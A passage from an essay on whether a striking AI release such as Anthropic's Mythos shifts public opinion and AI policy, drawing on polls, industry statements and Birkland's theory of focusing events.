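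A staged leak is also unlikely because two outside security researchers found those files among nearly 3,000 others, one of which had a title about an employee's parental leave. Making a model look dangerous can also cost a company money, as it did when Anthropic went months without selling Mythos to the public.

Epoch AI's June analysis supported Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to build attacks but did not settle its claims about finding flaws. Anthropic's partners also gave positive accounts, but they had been given early access. Amazon's cloud business said the model helped it find more ways to strengthen software it had already tested heavily, and Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both said it combined minor flaws into serious attacks.

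The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 shows only that releasing one strong model with safeguards did not cause visible disaster within weeks. Epoch AI concluded that if these abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Some of the leaked wording was still overblown. The draft described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", but the early version of Mythos was close to a rival that came out within a month.

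### Whether a leap wakes people up

One hopeful view is that a visible leap convinces people who ignored the trend that the danger is real. By mid-September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, had all spoken in favour of pacing development. They did so after Astra's launch, but also after the break-in and the researchers' warnings, so the launch can explain only part of their support. Annenberg's before-and-after figures suggest that Mythos did not alert the public at large to the danger.

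A leap can also intensify a race, because each side sees the other's progress as a reason to hurry. Trump resists slowing down because he fears China will gain an advantage. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans think the US must develop AI faster than China, though most also want development to slow. When the Reuters/Ipsos pollsters made people choose, 73% put safe development above staying ahead, and 23% chose staying ahead. Politicians can find support for either policy, depending on which poll question they cite. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Mythos Preview, which is too little time to train a model, so at most it may have chosen the release date in response.

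Marketing may weaken later warnings too. OpenAI's slogan for Astra was "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that the AGI era was beginning, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". If any of three models could mark the start, officials have no specific event to respond to. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus complaining that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Astra met one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition.

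Repeated claims may dull attention, but the evidence for this is thin. Fear of extinction fell between 2023 and 2024 as companies released one celebrated model after another. It then rose, and by late September 2026 a YouGov poll carried the headline *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Harford, an economist, worries that forecasts of AI doom draw attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He would rather people forecast smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, because observers can check those forecasts and learn something about the larger ones.

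### When attention becomes law

Political scientists have studied why some shocks change policy and others fade. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls these shocks "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, and they cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time.

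Mythos fits this description only in part. The news was sudden, and the leak made it public earlier than Anthropic had intended, but it revealed only a possible harm, with no identifiable victims. The Hugging Face break-in fits better because the harm was real and had a known target. But OpenAI itself broke the news, and the victim was a technology company, which few voters would identify with as they would with the residents of a flooded town.

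Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event matters most when organised groups are ready to use it. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups could point to the damage, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year after well over a decade of deadlock. Scientists and engineers likewise brought proposals after earthquakes. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant drew enormous attention but led to little new legislation, because supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already entrenched and both could use it.

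By September 2026, several of the conditions for political action on AI were in place. There were bills and a coalition that ranged from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, and 86% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac poll that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But the House was in recess, the president was opposed, and very few voters ranked AI among their top issues. After Sputnik, by contrast, Congress and the president created NASA within a year.

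Attention turns into policy much faster when the other conditions hold, as they did for data centres. Noise, water use and electricity bills are local harms that are easy to picture. Residents organised against particular sites, and state officials could act without Congress or the president. By August, New York and Texas had paused permits. The year's most alarming AI release, four months earlier, had left opinion about AI itself almost unchanged.
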